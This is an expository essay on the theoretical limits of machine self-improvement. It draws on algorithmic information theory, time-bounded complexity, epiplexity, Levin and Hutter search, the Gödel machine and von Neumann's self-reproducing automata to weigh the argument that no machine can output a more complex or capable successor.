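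Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, gives a short proof. Suppose a program checks every proof in the theory in turn until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. The program has to contain the theory's axioms and rules, the search instructions, and the number one million. If these take 5,000 bits, a 5,000-bit program prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is impossible, so the theory contains no such proof. Almost every record of two million coin flips has a complexity above a million bits, but the theory can't prove this for any one of them.

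Chaitin compared the theorem to weighing. He wanted to be able to say that nobody could derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. If he were right, a theorem-proving machine could become stronger only by adopting more complex axioms.

Logicians have rejected this interpretation since van Lambalgen's *Algorithmic information theory* (1989). One reason is that Chaitin's theorem limits how complex a theory can prove a string to be, not how complex its theorems can be. Don Fallis pointed out in 1996, as recounted in Salehi's *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023), that a theory proves infinitely many theorems, while only finitely many statements can be no more complex than its axioms. Every such theory must therefore prove theorems more complex than itself. Chaitin had already accepted this by 1992 and retreated to a narrower claim, essentially his original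 theorem.

Raatikainen shows that the complexity of axioms is also a poor measure of a theory's strength. One example is a theory whose axioms are a long list of equations of the form n = n, with enormous random numbers in place of n. The list is extremely complex but nearly useless, because the single axiom that everything equals itself implies all of it. He also gives a real example, primitive recursive arithmetic. This deliberately restricted theory of whole numbers appears to have more complex axioms than ZFC, although it can prove far less.

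The constant c is no better as a measure. According to Raatikainen, it is determined by the first machine, in a chosen numbering of the Turing machines, that runs forever without the theory being able to prove that it does. Changing the numbering can make c zero for any given theory. He admits that some of his numberings are bizarre, but his point holds for natural ones too. Adding to the theory the fact that this first machine never halts raises c, while adding the same fact about a later machine doesn't, and there is no reason to consider the first addition more powerful.

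In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue Chaitin's principle by measuring a statement's complexity minus its length. Salehi argues that this fails as well. If a statement S scores very high on this measure, then the statement "if a contradiction is true, then S" scores only slightly lower, yet every theory can prove it because it is true by logic alone. Some ways of weighing theories do satisfy the principle, but Salehi proves that any that uses whole numbers can take only finitely many values, so it must give the same weight to infinitely many theories of arithmetic.

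Complexity does set a limit for one kind of theorem, however. Chaitin defined the number Omega by adding up 1/2^k for each k-bit program that halts, counting only programs that mark their own ends. The first N binary digits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to N bits halt. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a theory of complexity K can determine at most K + c digits of Omega, where c is a constant. Chaitin concluded that mathematics has to be an open system, in which mathematicians add new axioms justified by their consequences. But most mathematical problems don't require finding digits of Omega, so this limit is of little help in judging how much ordinary mathematics a machine could do with the axioms it has.

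Shen's main result concerns adding complexity to a theory at random. A coin is tossed n times to produce a string x, and the theory gains an axiom saying that x has a complexity of at least n − 1,000. The chance that this axiom is false is below 2^−1000. If n is large enough, the original theory can't prove the axiom, so adding it makes the theory both more complex and stronger. But the axiom is useless for proving any theorem chosen in advance. If the theorem follows from the axiom for more than a tiny fraction of possible strings, the original theory can already prove that the axiom is true for at least one of those strings. The theorem follows whichever string it is, so the original theory can prove it without the coin tosses.

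Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues show in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013) that a theory with every true statement of the form "the complexity of x exceeds n" as an axiom is powerful enough to prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. They also find that random axioms may make some proofs much shorter, which could help a machine with limited time.

Legg uses Chaitin's method to show that powerful predictors are hard to verify as well as complex. Any given theory has a complexity limit, which he estimates at around 1,000 bits. For any level of complexity above that limit, the theory can't prove that any predictor learns every sequence up to that level. A parent that required such a proof could never approve a child with this ability, even if it had produced one. Legg concludes that beyond some point, developing very general predictors must rely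 mainly on experiment.

The same method also undermines the best reading of Troynikov's argument, which assumes that the parent is the shortest program at its level of accuracy. Suppose a theory could prove this about some program of a million bits or more. A much shorter program could search through the theory's proofs until it found such a proof, then run the program that the proof was about. The shorter program would make exactly the same predictions, so the proof would be wrong. Therefore, no sound theory can prove that any particular parent above a certain length meets Troynikov's condition.

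## What computing time adds

Algorithmic complexity counts the bits in a program but not the steps it takes to run, and a short program for perfect chess can take a great many steps. It can follow every line of play to its end, mark each finished game as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards, assuming that both players always choose their best move. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), this method, called minimax, needs only a short program, and the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes.

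Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has about 10^120 lines of play, allowing 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves in a 40-move game. Even if each line took only one step, a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need 10^102 seconds to choose its first move, more than 10^84 times the age of the universe. Storing the value of each position would avoid much repeated work, but no computer could hold that many values.

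Suppose this program prints a successor that searches only six moves ahead for each side and then counts the pieces. With about 30 choices at each turn, the successor examines 30^12, or about 5 × 10^17, continuations, which takes the same machine about half a second. Its text differs only slightly from its parent's, so its K is greater by at most the usual constant. The parent plays better if there is no time limit, but only the successor can produce a reasonable move in the time a person could wait.

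AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. If the training run is closed, the Kolmogorov complexity of the parameters can't exceed the combined length of the rules, the training program and its random seed, plus a constant, because that program prints them after thousands of hours of computing. The parameters still look like a great deal of information, and Finzi and colleagues argue that the computing itself produces the information, at least for anyone without unlimited time.

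### Three measures that count time

Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) uses a version in which t depends on the length of x. K^t(x) is never lower than K(x), and it falls towards K(x) as t rises. If t allows enough time to print x, K^t(x) can't be much higher than the length of x, because a program can contain x and print it.

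A closed deterministic process can raise K^t from a low value to that ceiling. For example, if the limit is a trillion steps, a program can run every program shorter than 10,000 bits for that long, list everything they print, and then print the first 10,000-bit string that isn't on the list. There are fewer than 2^10,000 programs that short, so at least one string must be missing. The printed string has a K^t of at least 10,000 bits, because no shorter program prints it within the limit. Its K is at most the length of the program that found it, perhaps 1,000 bits.

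But the search takes more than 10^3,000 steps. A process can't raise K^t much above the length of its own description until it has run for roughly t steps, because before then, rerunning the process would print the result within t steps.

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, counts running time instead of limiting it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes it as measuring description length and running time together. Kt(x) is the lowest total, among all programs that print x, of the program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total, so a 1,000-bit program that runs for a billion steps scores about 1,030, the same as a 1,020-bit program that runs for a thousand steps.

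A closed deterministic process can raise Kt only very slowly. As with K, specifying the number of steps s adds about log s bits. Running for that long adds about log s more, so Kt rises by at most about 2 log s, plus smaller terms. For the sealed computer that runs for a year at three billion steps a second, this is about 113 bits. Unlike K, both Kt and K^t are computable in principle, because a program can try every candidate within the limits, but this is far too slow to be practical.

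Charles Bennett's logical depth, introduced in 1988, is roughly the number of steps that a nearly shortest program takes to print a string. More exactly, the depth of a string x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program that prints x, excluding any program that can be compressed by s bits or more. A deep string has a short description, but computing the string from it takes a long time. A million zeros are shallow because a tiny program prints them quickly. A record of a million coin flips is also shallow, because the best program contains the record and copies it out.

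Bennett's slow-growth law says that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. For a short deterministic process, the proof is simple:

1. Suppose program p prints x in d steps, and a short program q turns x into y in t steps.
2. Running p and then q prints y in about d + t steps.
3. If p is hard to compress, so is the combined program, except that it may be possible to save up to about the length of q.
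4. The depth of y is therefore at most about d + t, at a significance level that is looser by about the length of q.

A closed process can therefore add depth for as long as it runs, but only about one step of depth for each step it runs. This limit fits the intuition that nothing comes from nothing better than any limit on K does, because a machine can't quickly print the result of a long computation unless it already contains that result or something nearly as deep.

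These measures all concern the work of producing a text, not the ability of the program when someone runs it. The successor chess program that looks six moves ahead took moments to print, yet it chooses a move more than 10^102 times faster than its parent. Conversely, a billion rounds of pointless scrambling would probably produce a deep but useless string.

### A short seed and a long output

Time-bounded complexity also doesn't fully capture what a limited observer can learn. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output. The output's K is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and the same upper bound applies to its K^t because the generator is fast.

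Yet someone who sees the output but not the seed has no practical way to compress it. Trying all 2^256 seeds (about 10^77) at 10^18 a second would take about 10^59 seconds. K^t is low because a short, fast program for the output exists, but the observer would still have to find that program.

Cryptographers call a generator secure if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. A test runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of its input. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist.

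### Information for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes account of this. It applies to a source of data X, such as a generator with a randomly chosen seed, rather than to a single string. A model of the source is a program that gives each possible outcome a probability and runs within T steps. Recording an outcome takes log(1/p) bits if the model gave it probability p, so better predictions make the data cheaper to record. The best model P is the one with the lowest value of

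|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the model's length in bits and E is the average over the possible data. The length of this best model is the epiplexity of X (the name is short for "epistemic complexity"). The second term is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity stands for the structure that an observer with T steps can extract, and time-bounded entropy for what still looks random to that observer.

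For example, suppose the data is a million bits long. A 100-bit model that treats every bit as a coin flip leaves all million bits to record, for a total of 1,000,100 bits. A 50,000-bit model that captures some patterns leaves 800,000 bits to record, for a total of 850,000. If no other model has a lower total, the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 800,000.

For secure generators, the paper proves that the time-bounded entropy is almost the full length of the output, while the epiplexity is close to a small constant. So in the earlier example, a deterministic program turns 256 unpredictable bits into nearly a million. Building one seed into the model wouldn't help, because the model would then fit only one of the 2^256 possible outputs. This doesn't contradict the theorem on outputs, because K has hardly changed. The new information exists only for observers who can't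 reverse the computation.

A generator creates only randomness, and a machine that improves itself needs something more useful. The experiments use elementary cellular automata to look for structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, and each cell is 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 2^8 = 256 rules.

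Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They estimated the epiplexity and entropy of 100 million tokens (units of data) of output. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly, and both quantities were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the output had maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving, and both quantities were substantial. The three programs that generated the data differ by at most eight bits, so program length explains little of the difference in what the networks could learn.

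In another experiment, the network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with up to five cells of the 32-cell starting row hidden. The remaining error settled at exactly the number of hidden bits, which is the lowest possible. The computing needed to reach it grew exponentially with that number, so the network had probably learned to try possible values for the hidden cells and check them against the output as it appeared. The program that generated the data only ran the rule forwards and removed some cells, so a learner can acquire a method that its data source never used.

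More computing can also reduce the amount of structure a network extracts. When the task was to predict 64 steps of rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly and others worked through 16 intermediate stages. With limited computing, the direct networks did better and extracted more structure as their budget grew. Above a threshold, the staged networks did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. Similarly, a chess player with unlimited time needs only the rules and minimax, while one with a second per move needs to know much more.

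The researchers also trained networks of up to 160 million parameters on about five billion characters of chess game records. Putting the final position before the moves made the games harder to predict than putting it after them, but also gave higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, a 10-million-parameter network that had learned from records with the position first was much better at judging which side was ahead than one that had learned from the other order, but only about as good at solving chess puzzles.

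The paper's estimates go far beyond what it proves. Assuming one-way functions exist, it proves that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, up to a constant factor. For a trillion bits, that logarithm is about 40. The paper's formula for large networks, with its figures for ordinary text, gives about 90 billion bits of structure in a trillion tokens if computing is unlimited. The simpler estimation method, which uses the area under a network's learning curve, isn't rigorous and typically gives results several times higher than the more careful one. Both methods consider only neural networks with a particular design and training procedure, not all programs that run within the time limit.

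According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither way of estimating epiplexity naturally provides a signal that takes little compute and can train a network directly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. That matters for self-improvement, because a parent program can often give its child the code. But the child also needs enough time to run it. Code for perfect chess doesn't help a player that has only one second to run it. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to that task.

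### Short programs that search for faster ones

Levin also showed in 1973 how a short program can match the fastest possible method for a problem to within a constant factor. His universal search works on any problem with a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. It runs all programs in parallel, gives each n-bit program a fraction 1/2^n of the time, and checks their output. If some n-bit program can find and check a solution in t steps, universal search succeeds within about 2^n × t steps. The logarithm of this bound is n + log t, the same sum that defines Kt.

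The factor 2^n doesn't depend on the size of the problem. So for factoring integers, a universal search program written today would be as fast as the best program anyone will ever write, except for a constant factor. The search program itself might be only a few thousand bits long. This is further evidence against the premise that a machine needs a higher K to do more, but universal search is of little practical use. If the best program is only 100 bits long, the constant factor is about 10^30. On a machine that takes 10^18 steps a second, universal search would take about 40,000 years for each step of the best program.

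Hutter devised a related method that starts with a slow but correct program. It searches for proofs that other programs give the same answers within a stated time limit, and switches to the fastest it has found. It takes at most about five times as long as the best program covered by such a proof, plus the time needed to calculate the time limits and a constant for the proof search. The constant is again astronomically large.

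Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, applies proof search to its own code. It starts with a program for its ordinary work, a score to maximise, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its surroundings. A proof searcher looks for a proof that rewriting some of the code now would lead to a higher expected score than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. The machine can rewrite the proof searcher too, so it can get better at improving itself. If the machine is closed, its K can grow only logarithmically with the number of rewrites, but that limit does not prevent each version from being much faster than the last.

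The machine will miss any improvement that it can't prove from its axioms, however useful. Finding the first proof is also very hard. If specifying that proof takes 300 yes-or-no choices, blind search may have to test 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, candidates. Until it finds a proof, the machine is no better than its initial program. The example therefore refutes a general claim that self-improvement is impossible, but gives little reason to expect it soon from a machine that searches blindly.

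### Whether a faster machine is a smarter one

Some people would deny that any gain in speed is a gain in intelligence. In *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (Mind Matters), the computer engineer Eric Holloway argues that a computer of any speed or design can do no more than a Turing machine. He calls a system smart only if it passes the Lovelace test, meaning that it produces output unexpected even to someone who fully knows its components and how they interact. He says people can always completely understand what a Turing machine does because its parts are simple, and he concludes that no computer will ever be smart.

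The first part of this argument is sound for ordinary computers, because a slow machine with enough time and memory can compute anything a fast one can. But it doesn't follow that a machine made of simple parts can be completely understood. The rules of a five-state Turing machine fit on a postcard, yet mathematicians needed about sixty years to establish how long such machines can run before halting. If "fully known" instead means that someone has already worked out every output, no deterministic system can pass the test. Holloway also writes that a Turing machine can model all physical phenomena, so human brains would fail as well, unless thinking depends on something nonphysical.

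A defender can drop the Lovelace test and define intelligence as what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory. Speed then doesn't count, but neither does almost anything else, because every universal machine has the same intelligence under this definition, including a 1980s home computer with enough added storage. No computer could produce a more intelligent computer, but this would place no limit on how well its successors could play chess or design engines in an afternoon.

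Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, argues in *Reductio ad Absurdum* that such a definition can't describe intelligence at all. He complains that Turing's model of computation leaves out time and energy, which he considers key reasons why intelligence exists. Animals have limited energy and must act before it is too late. He argues that with unbounded time, a complete search of all possibilities would solve any problem, so intelligence would be unnecessary.

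He overstates the case in two ways. Exhaustive search can't solve the halting problem however long it runs, and the Turing model doesn't require ignoring time, since a machine's steps are easy to count. Computational complexity theory is built on counting them. But he is right that a theory of what machines can eventually compute doesn't cover what they can do by a deadline. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly argues that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might come to understand human civilisation, although no real ant will.

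A more serious objection is that extra speed may bring only small gains. If each turn in chess multiplies the possibilities by 30, a machine that runs 1,000 times faster can look only about one more move ahead for each player. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who applies this reasoning to AI design. He says that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

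This figure doesn't fit his example. If a team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, and the AI can do twice as much design work in the same time, its successor should reach √8, or about 2.8. The next would reach about 3.4, and the series would approach 4 without passing it. On these assumptions, each machine still produces a more intelligent one, but there is no runaway growth.

The difficulty of a problem also depends on how good the answer has to be. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the worst case, it becomes extremely hard as cities are added. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports an exact solution for 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. For a delivery company, a program that finds a nearly perfect route overnight is more useful than one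 that would take billions of years to find the perfect route.

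## What chance, selection and outside data add

The limits on algorithmic complexity, K, apply to closed systems. The theorem on outputs still holds in an open system, but the input includes everything the machine has taken in from outside. The output can be as complex as the machine and all that input together, which may be far more than the machine alone.

### Complexity from coin flips

The simplest kind of input is chance. Because short programs are so few, hardly any records of coin flips can be compressed much. If x is the record of n fair flips, then

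P[K(x) < n − c] < 2^−c.

For 1,000 flips, the probability that K is below 970 is less than one in a billion.

Suppose a machine with a K of 1,000 bits collects a million random bits from a Geiger counter and prints a successor that stores them all in a table. The successor's K is almost certainly close to a million bits, about a thousand times that of the first machine, so Mahoney's claim that no machine can output a more complex one is wrong in this case.

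Random changes to an existing system have the same effect. Yudkowsky's example in *Complexity and Intelligence* is someone who makes a few million scattered changes to a simulated ecosystem. An exact description of the result would have to include a list of the changes. If a simple program fills a billion bits of memory and someone then flips a million of those bits at random, the list takes about 11.4 million bits. Yudkowsky notes that changes made for a purpose add much less, because stating the purpose can replace the list.

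The complexity that chance adds is mostly useless. A successor that picks its chess moves from a random table plays at random. If a machine uses coin flips as program code, it will write any particular 100-bit program once in 2^100 attempts on average, and 100 bits is only about twelve characters of ordinary text.

### What a test adds

Chance can be useful when a test shows which changes help, so that the rest can be discarded. Suppose a robot gathers berries in a forest with 1,000 kinds, some edible and some poisonous, and no rule predicts which are poisonous. Its maker fills the robot's table of answers by flipping a coin for each kind, so about 500 answers are right. A laboratory then checks the table against real berries and reports only the number of right answers. The robot changes one answer at a time, keeps the change if the score rises, and reverses it if the score falls. After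 about 1,000 tests, every answer is right.

The table's K is about 1,000 bits at both the start and the end, so selection hasn't made it more complex. But its mutual information with the forest, meaning the number of bits it contains about the berries, rises from almost nothing to about 1,000. That information comes from the berries through the laboratory, at one bit per test.

How much information a test provides depends on what it reports. If the laboratory reported only whether the whole table was right, the robot would face 2^1,000 possible tables, and almost every test would give it almost no information. Choosing the best of 1,000 offspring provides at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits.

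Selection can also reduce complexity. If every even-numbered kind of berry were poisonous, the same procedure would replace a random table with one that a very short program could print. So chance can add complexity unrelated to the task, and a test makes what survives depend on what the test measures.

### Von Neumann's automata

In the berry example, one person built the robot and another ran the laboratory. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann asked whether machines could pass on and accumulate such changes by building one another. He discussed this in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death.

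He started from two contradictory beliefs, each of which seemed obvious to him. The first was that each generation has to be simpler than the last, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as instructions for the work. The second was that complexity can increase, because living things descend from organisms so much simpler that he found it inconceivable that the ancestors contained any description of their descendants.

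He used "complication" to mean something like "the potentiality to do things". He stressed that he meant how involved a thing's purposeful operations are, so his idea is closer to ability than to K.

To resolve the contradiction, he imagined a container with an almost unlimited supply of loose parts floating in it. They come in about a dozen kinds, including switches, rigid girders, muscles that contract, and devices that join or cut. He ignored fuel and energy. A chain of girders serves as a tape, with a side piece for 1 and no side piece for 0. The machine has three components:

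- The constructor, A, receives a tape with instructions for building some machine X. It collects parts and builds X, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier, B, turns any tape into two identical tapes.
- The controller, C, makes B copy the tape and then makes A build X from one copy. It attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

Von Neumann said that, up to this point, one could still believe that complication only declines. A builds X only when it receives a complete description of X, which he considered as complex as X itself. The theorem on outputs leads to the same conclusion, because the tape containing the description is input.

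If the tape holds the instructions for A + B + C, the machine builds another A + B + C and attaches a copy of the tape, so it has reproduced. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress, because A follows the instructions while B copies them without following them.

The tape can also include instructions for a further device, D. An A + B + C with this tape will build an A + B + C + D with the same tape. The offspring has everything its parent had, plus D, and it can reproduce. If complication means the number of working parts, the parent has built a machine more complicated than itself.

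The gain is much less impressive when measured by K. The instructions for D were already on the parent's tape, so the parent and its tape together were about as complex as the offspring and its tape. A defender of the complexity argument can reasonably ask who wrote those instructions.

Von Neumann's answer was mutation, which he defined as a random change to one element anywhere in the system. Damage to A, B or C usually stops the machine from reproducing. A change to the part of the tape that describes them usually makes the offspring sterile. But if the change falls in the instructions for D, the machine builds a different device, D′, and B copies the changed tape for every later generation. For example, the instructions for D might include a binary number that sets how many sensors to attach. Changing it from 011 to 111 gives the offspring, and its own offspring, seven sensors instead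 of three.

This answers the defender, because nobody wrote the new instruction. On a tape of a million bits, specifying which bit changed takes about 20 bits. A line of machines that keeps one random change per generation can therefore gain up to 20 bits of complexity each generation, whereas a closed line gains only about 20 bits in total over its first million generations. The tape can't hold more than a million bits, so later growth also requires changes that lengthen the tape.

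### The threshold

Von Neumann used this construction to argue for a critical size, below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which they can build more complicated ones. He thought the idea would hold even with a crude count of parts. He guessed that the minimum was "in the millions" for parts as simple as his, but admitted he had no good estimate.

His construction supports the upper half of this claim much better than the lower half. A single design that can build machines more complicated than itself shows that this is possible. To show that smaller machines can't do it, he would have had to rule out every smaller design, but in the lecture he cites only the everyday experience that machine tools make simpler things. De Blanc's machine, which prints copies of itself with ever higher model numbers, also shows that K can rise slowly in a very small machine, so the threshold,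 if there is one, must apply to a kind of complication other than K.

Von Neumann said the whole matter would stay vague until someone defined complication correctly. He compared this with physics, where people had studied simple systems for a long time before they had clear concepts of energy and entropy. In an unfinished manuscript that he began around 1952, he asked whether machines that build machines can progress to more complicated and more efficient types. He expected to prove that machines can reproduce, but wrote that the question of progress first needed a clearer formulation, especially of "efficiency".

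### Reproduction or growth

Barry McMullin argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that von Neumann's main problem was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves, with no fixed limit on how far this can go, and not self-reproduction, as many readers have thought. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* likewise describes him as looking for the threshold rather than for a way to make machines reproduce.

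McMullin supports his reading by showing that self-reproduction by itself means little. Burks described a grid where a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, so each cell "reproduces" next door. In 1970 he proposed counting only reproducing machines that are also Turing machines. Three years later, Gabor Herman met that condition with cells that spread like a crystal and also compute, though they are simpler than von Neumann's. Christopher Langton then proposed in 1984 that the machine must copy its description and decode it in separate steps. His own small loop of cells does this, and McMullin considers it clearly trivial too, though he marks "clearly" with a question mark.

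Von Neumann had already addressed crystals by requiring that a reproducing machine also be able to pass on mutations. McMullin goes further, saying that a solution would be a whole class of machines, from simple to very complex, in which building and mutation lead from each machine to the others. The machines A + B + C + D form such a class, because D can be any device and a change to the tape can turn one D into another.

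Even if a path to greater complexity exists, machines may not take it. McMullin adds that the ability of every machine in the class to reproduce is necessary but not sufficient for Darwinian selection. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish (2002) measured the complexity of organisms in Tierra, a computer world where self-copying programs compete and mutate. He found no increase in a run designed not to favour programs by size. Short programs often copy themselves faster, and selection favours a long one only if the extra length helps it survive. This is only one run of one system, but it is a reason not to assume that chance and selection are enough to produce steady growth in complexity.

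### Data from the senses

A machine with a camera or a keyboard doesn't have to rely on chance. McCabe, after stating the theorem correctly, remarked in an aside that the input to any real device "will have a huge complexity anyway, so the whole issue is moot."

Rough figures support him. Suppose a camera takes 30 one-megapixel pictures a second, and the last bit of each pixel's brightness is random noise. The camera then takes in 30 million incompressible bits every second, while the sealed computer described earlier could raise its K by only about 57 bits in a year. So the theorem on outputs sets no practical limit for almost any machine with sensors.

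McCabe is right about the theorem, but his remark doesn't show how much the machine can learn. Noise from a camera in a dark room also raises K, but the machine learns nothing about the world from it. The useful quantity is how much information the input contains about the machine's tasks, which can be small even when the input is enormous.

The comparison of genes and brains in Mahoney's first message is a stronger argument for outside data. If the 10^9 bits of knowledge in a brain can't be compressed much, the 10^7 bits in the genes account for at most about 1% of them, and the rest must have come from the senses or from chance. This argument for recursive self-improvement (RSI) appears a few lines above the claim that a Turing machine can't output a more complex one, and the two are consistent only because a brain isn't a closed system.

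### What Mahoney excluded

Mahoney would reply that a growing brain isn't improving itself, because his September 2008 definition excludes human education, evolution and machine learning. He banned outside information and also required the agents making an improvement to know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it.

His further reason was that, in the cases he excluded, the agents and the larger system have different goals. A teacher and a student want different things. Evolution selects for competitive fitness, while animals want to eat, have sex and stay alive. An economy tends towards an organisation that can support a large population, while the people in it are trying to make money.

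These exclusions make sense because Mahoney wanted to model what a machine can do unaided, which requires removing outside help. A student who copies every answer from the teacher's sheet gets better marks, but it would be odd to credit the student with the improvement.

But his two conditions don't fit together well, because the difference in goals has nothing to do with whether information comes from outside. A scientist who does experiments to become a better scientist chooses the goal and judges the results, yet learns from nature at every step. Several things Mahoney was willing to count as self-improvement also need outside data. These include accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate knowledge, and genetically engineering people for larger brains, which would take years of laboratory work. Engineers who use computers to design faster ones also have to build the chips and measure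 them.

Even Mahoney's proposed models aren't closed. The chess duels in his message of 20 June rely on randomly modified copies, and his rule that only the parent may judge its children excludes an outside judge but not chance. If the modifications are truly random, the children can be far more complex than the parent. The complexity argument therefore doesn't apply to these models, although his separate objection, that the contest might detect intelligence too weakly, still applies.

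### Whether anyone proposes a closed system

The complexity argument is close to true for a machine that starts with a fixed program and never receives another bit, but the people who expect self-improving machines don't have such a machine in mind. In his first message, Mahoney described their premise as people enhancing their own brains, moving their minds into computers and upgrading them, or building more intelligent machines. All of these involve engineers, factories and measurements, which bring in outside information.

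Current definitions, including the loose and strict ones that METR compares, don't require a closed system either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a system that improves its own architecture, training process or code, then uses the better version to make further improvements. Training normally takes in data, so this description doesn't rule out outside input.

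Yampolskiy does consider the closed case. He lists as an open question whether RSI can happen in an isolated system or needs the environment, the internet, people or other AI agents. The answer matters to him because isolating such a system is one way to experiment with it safely. Self-play in chess and Reddy's prime-finding program can also be closed.

The complexity argument applies to these systems, but it rules out little that their designers want. Someone could load a system with a library before isolating it. A trillion bytes of text is eight trillion bits, and even if it compresses to a tenth of that, the isolated machine starts with a K of hundreds of billions of bits. That is far more material than it needs for many improvements that don't raise K, such as finding faster methods or proving theorems from the books it holds.

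### Outside data and mathematics

Yudkowsky has another reason for denying that a mind needs outside data to get better at mathematics. He argues that a closed machine with unlimited memory could list every experience it might have within some number of steps, and its reaction to each, without raising its K. If the machine has already worked out how it would respond to seeing a brilliant proof in the sky, actually seeing it can't teach the machine any mathematics it couldn't have found without outside data.

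He considers one possible exception, a light in the sky whose flashes show whether each program will halt. An observer who couldn't already solve such problems would have no way to know whether the answers were right. It would have to come into existence already trusting the light, and the light's answers would have to be right. He adds that no light can give all the right answers in any universe that a computer could simulate.

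The argument is about what a machine could do in principle, and it depends mainly on the assumption of unlimited memory. A page of 2,000 characters holds about 16,000 bits, so a machine that wrote out every possible page would have to produce about 10^4,800 of them. If someone sends it the page with the proof it is looking for, it can check the proof in moments. Other people's mathematics is valuable outside data for any machine with limited time, because it saves a search the machine could never finish. Yudkowsky allows that a mind running on something like a laptop might be much more limited in practice.

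He also limits his claim to mathematics. He writes that looking at the stars is good for finding out where in the universe you are, which you can't learn from any amount of imagined experience. The berry-gathering robot also needs observations. With enough time, a closed machine could print all 2^1,000 possible tables of berries, including the correct one, but it would have to test some berries to identify it.

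## Theorems that resemble conservation laws

It follows from a theorem that the robot can't work out which berries are poisonous by thinking. Several theorems limit what computing can add, and some have "conservation" in their names. A defender of the conservation argument could try to use one of them instead of the comparison with energy. That theorem would have to limit ability itself, and its assumptions would have to hold for real machines.

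### A hidden coin

A commenter in the online discussion of Troynikov's argument gives the example of someone flipping a coin and hiding the result. A machine that hasn't seen the result can't build a successor that knows how the coin landed. The successor may be far better at physics, but if it has received nothing that depends on the coin, it can only guess.

The data processing inequality makes this general. It applies to a chain Z → X → Y, in which Y depends on Z only through X. For example, Z is the coin, X is a witness's report, and Y is what a listener hears over a bad phone line. If I(Z; X) is the mutual information between Z and X, then

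I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; X).

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the reason. Given X, Y adds no information about Z, so X and Y together contain exactly as much information about Z as X alone. Y alone can't contain more than the two together.

Suppose the witness reports a fair coin toss correctly 90% of the time, so the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. If the listener hears the report correctly 90% of the time, what they hear is right 82% of the time and gives them about 0.32 bits. The listener cannot get back to 0.53 bits by analyzing what they heard.

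This inequality concerns averages over random quantities. Leonid Levin proves a version for individual strings in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). He defines the mutual information of two strings as

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair. This is how many bits one saves by describing x and y together instead of separately. Two copies of the same record of a million coin flips share about a million bits, while two unrelated records share almost none.

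Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, states the result as

I(A(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c,

where A is any algorithm that produces an output from x, and c depends on A but not on x or y. Roughly speaking, if A(x) helps to describe y, then x does too, because anyone with x can run A. The constant allows for an algorithm that has facts about y built into it.

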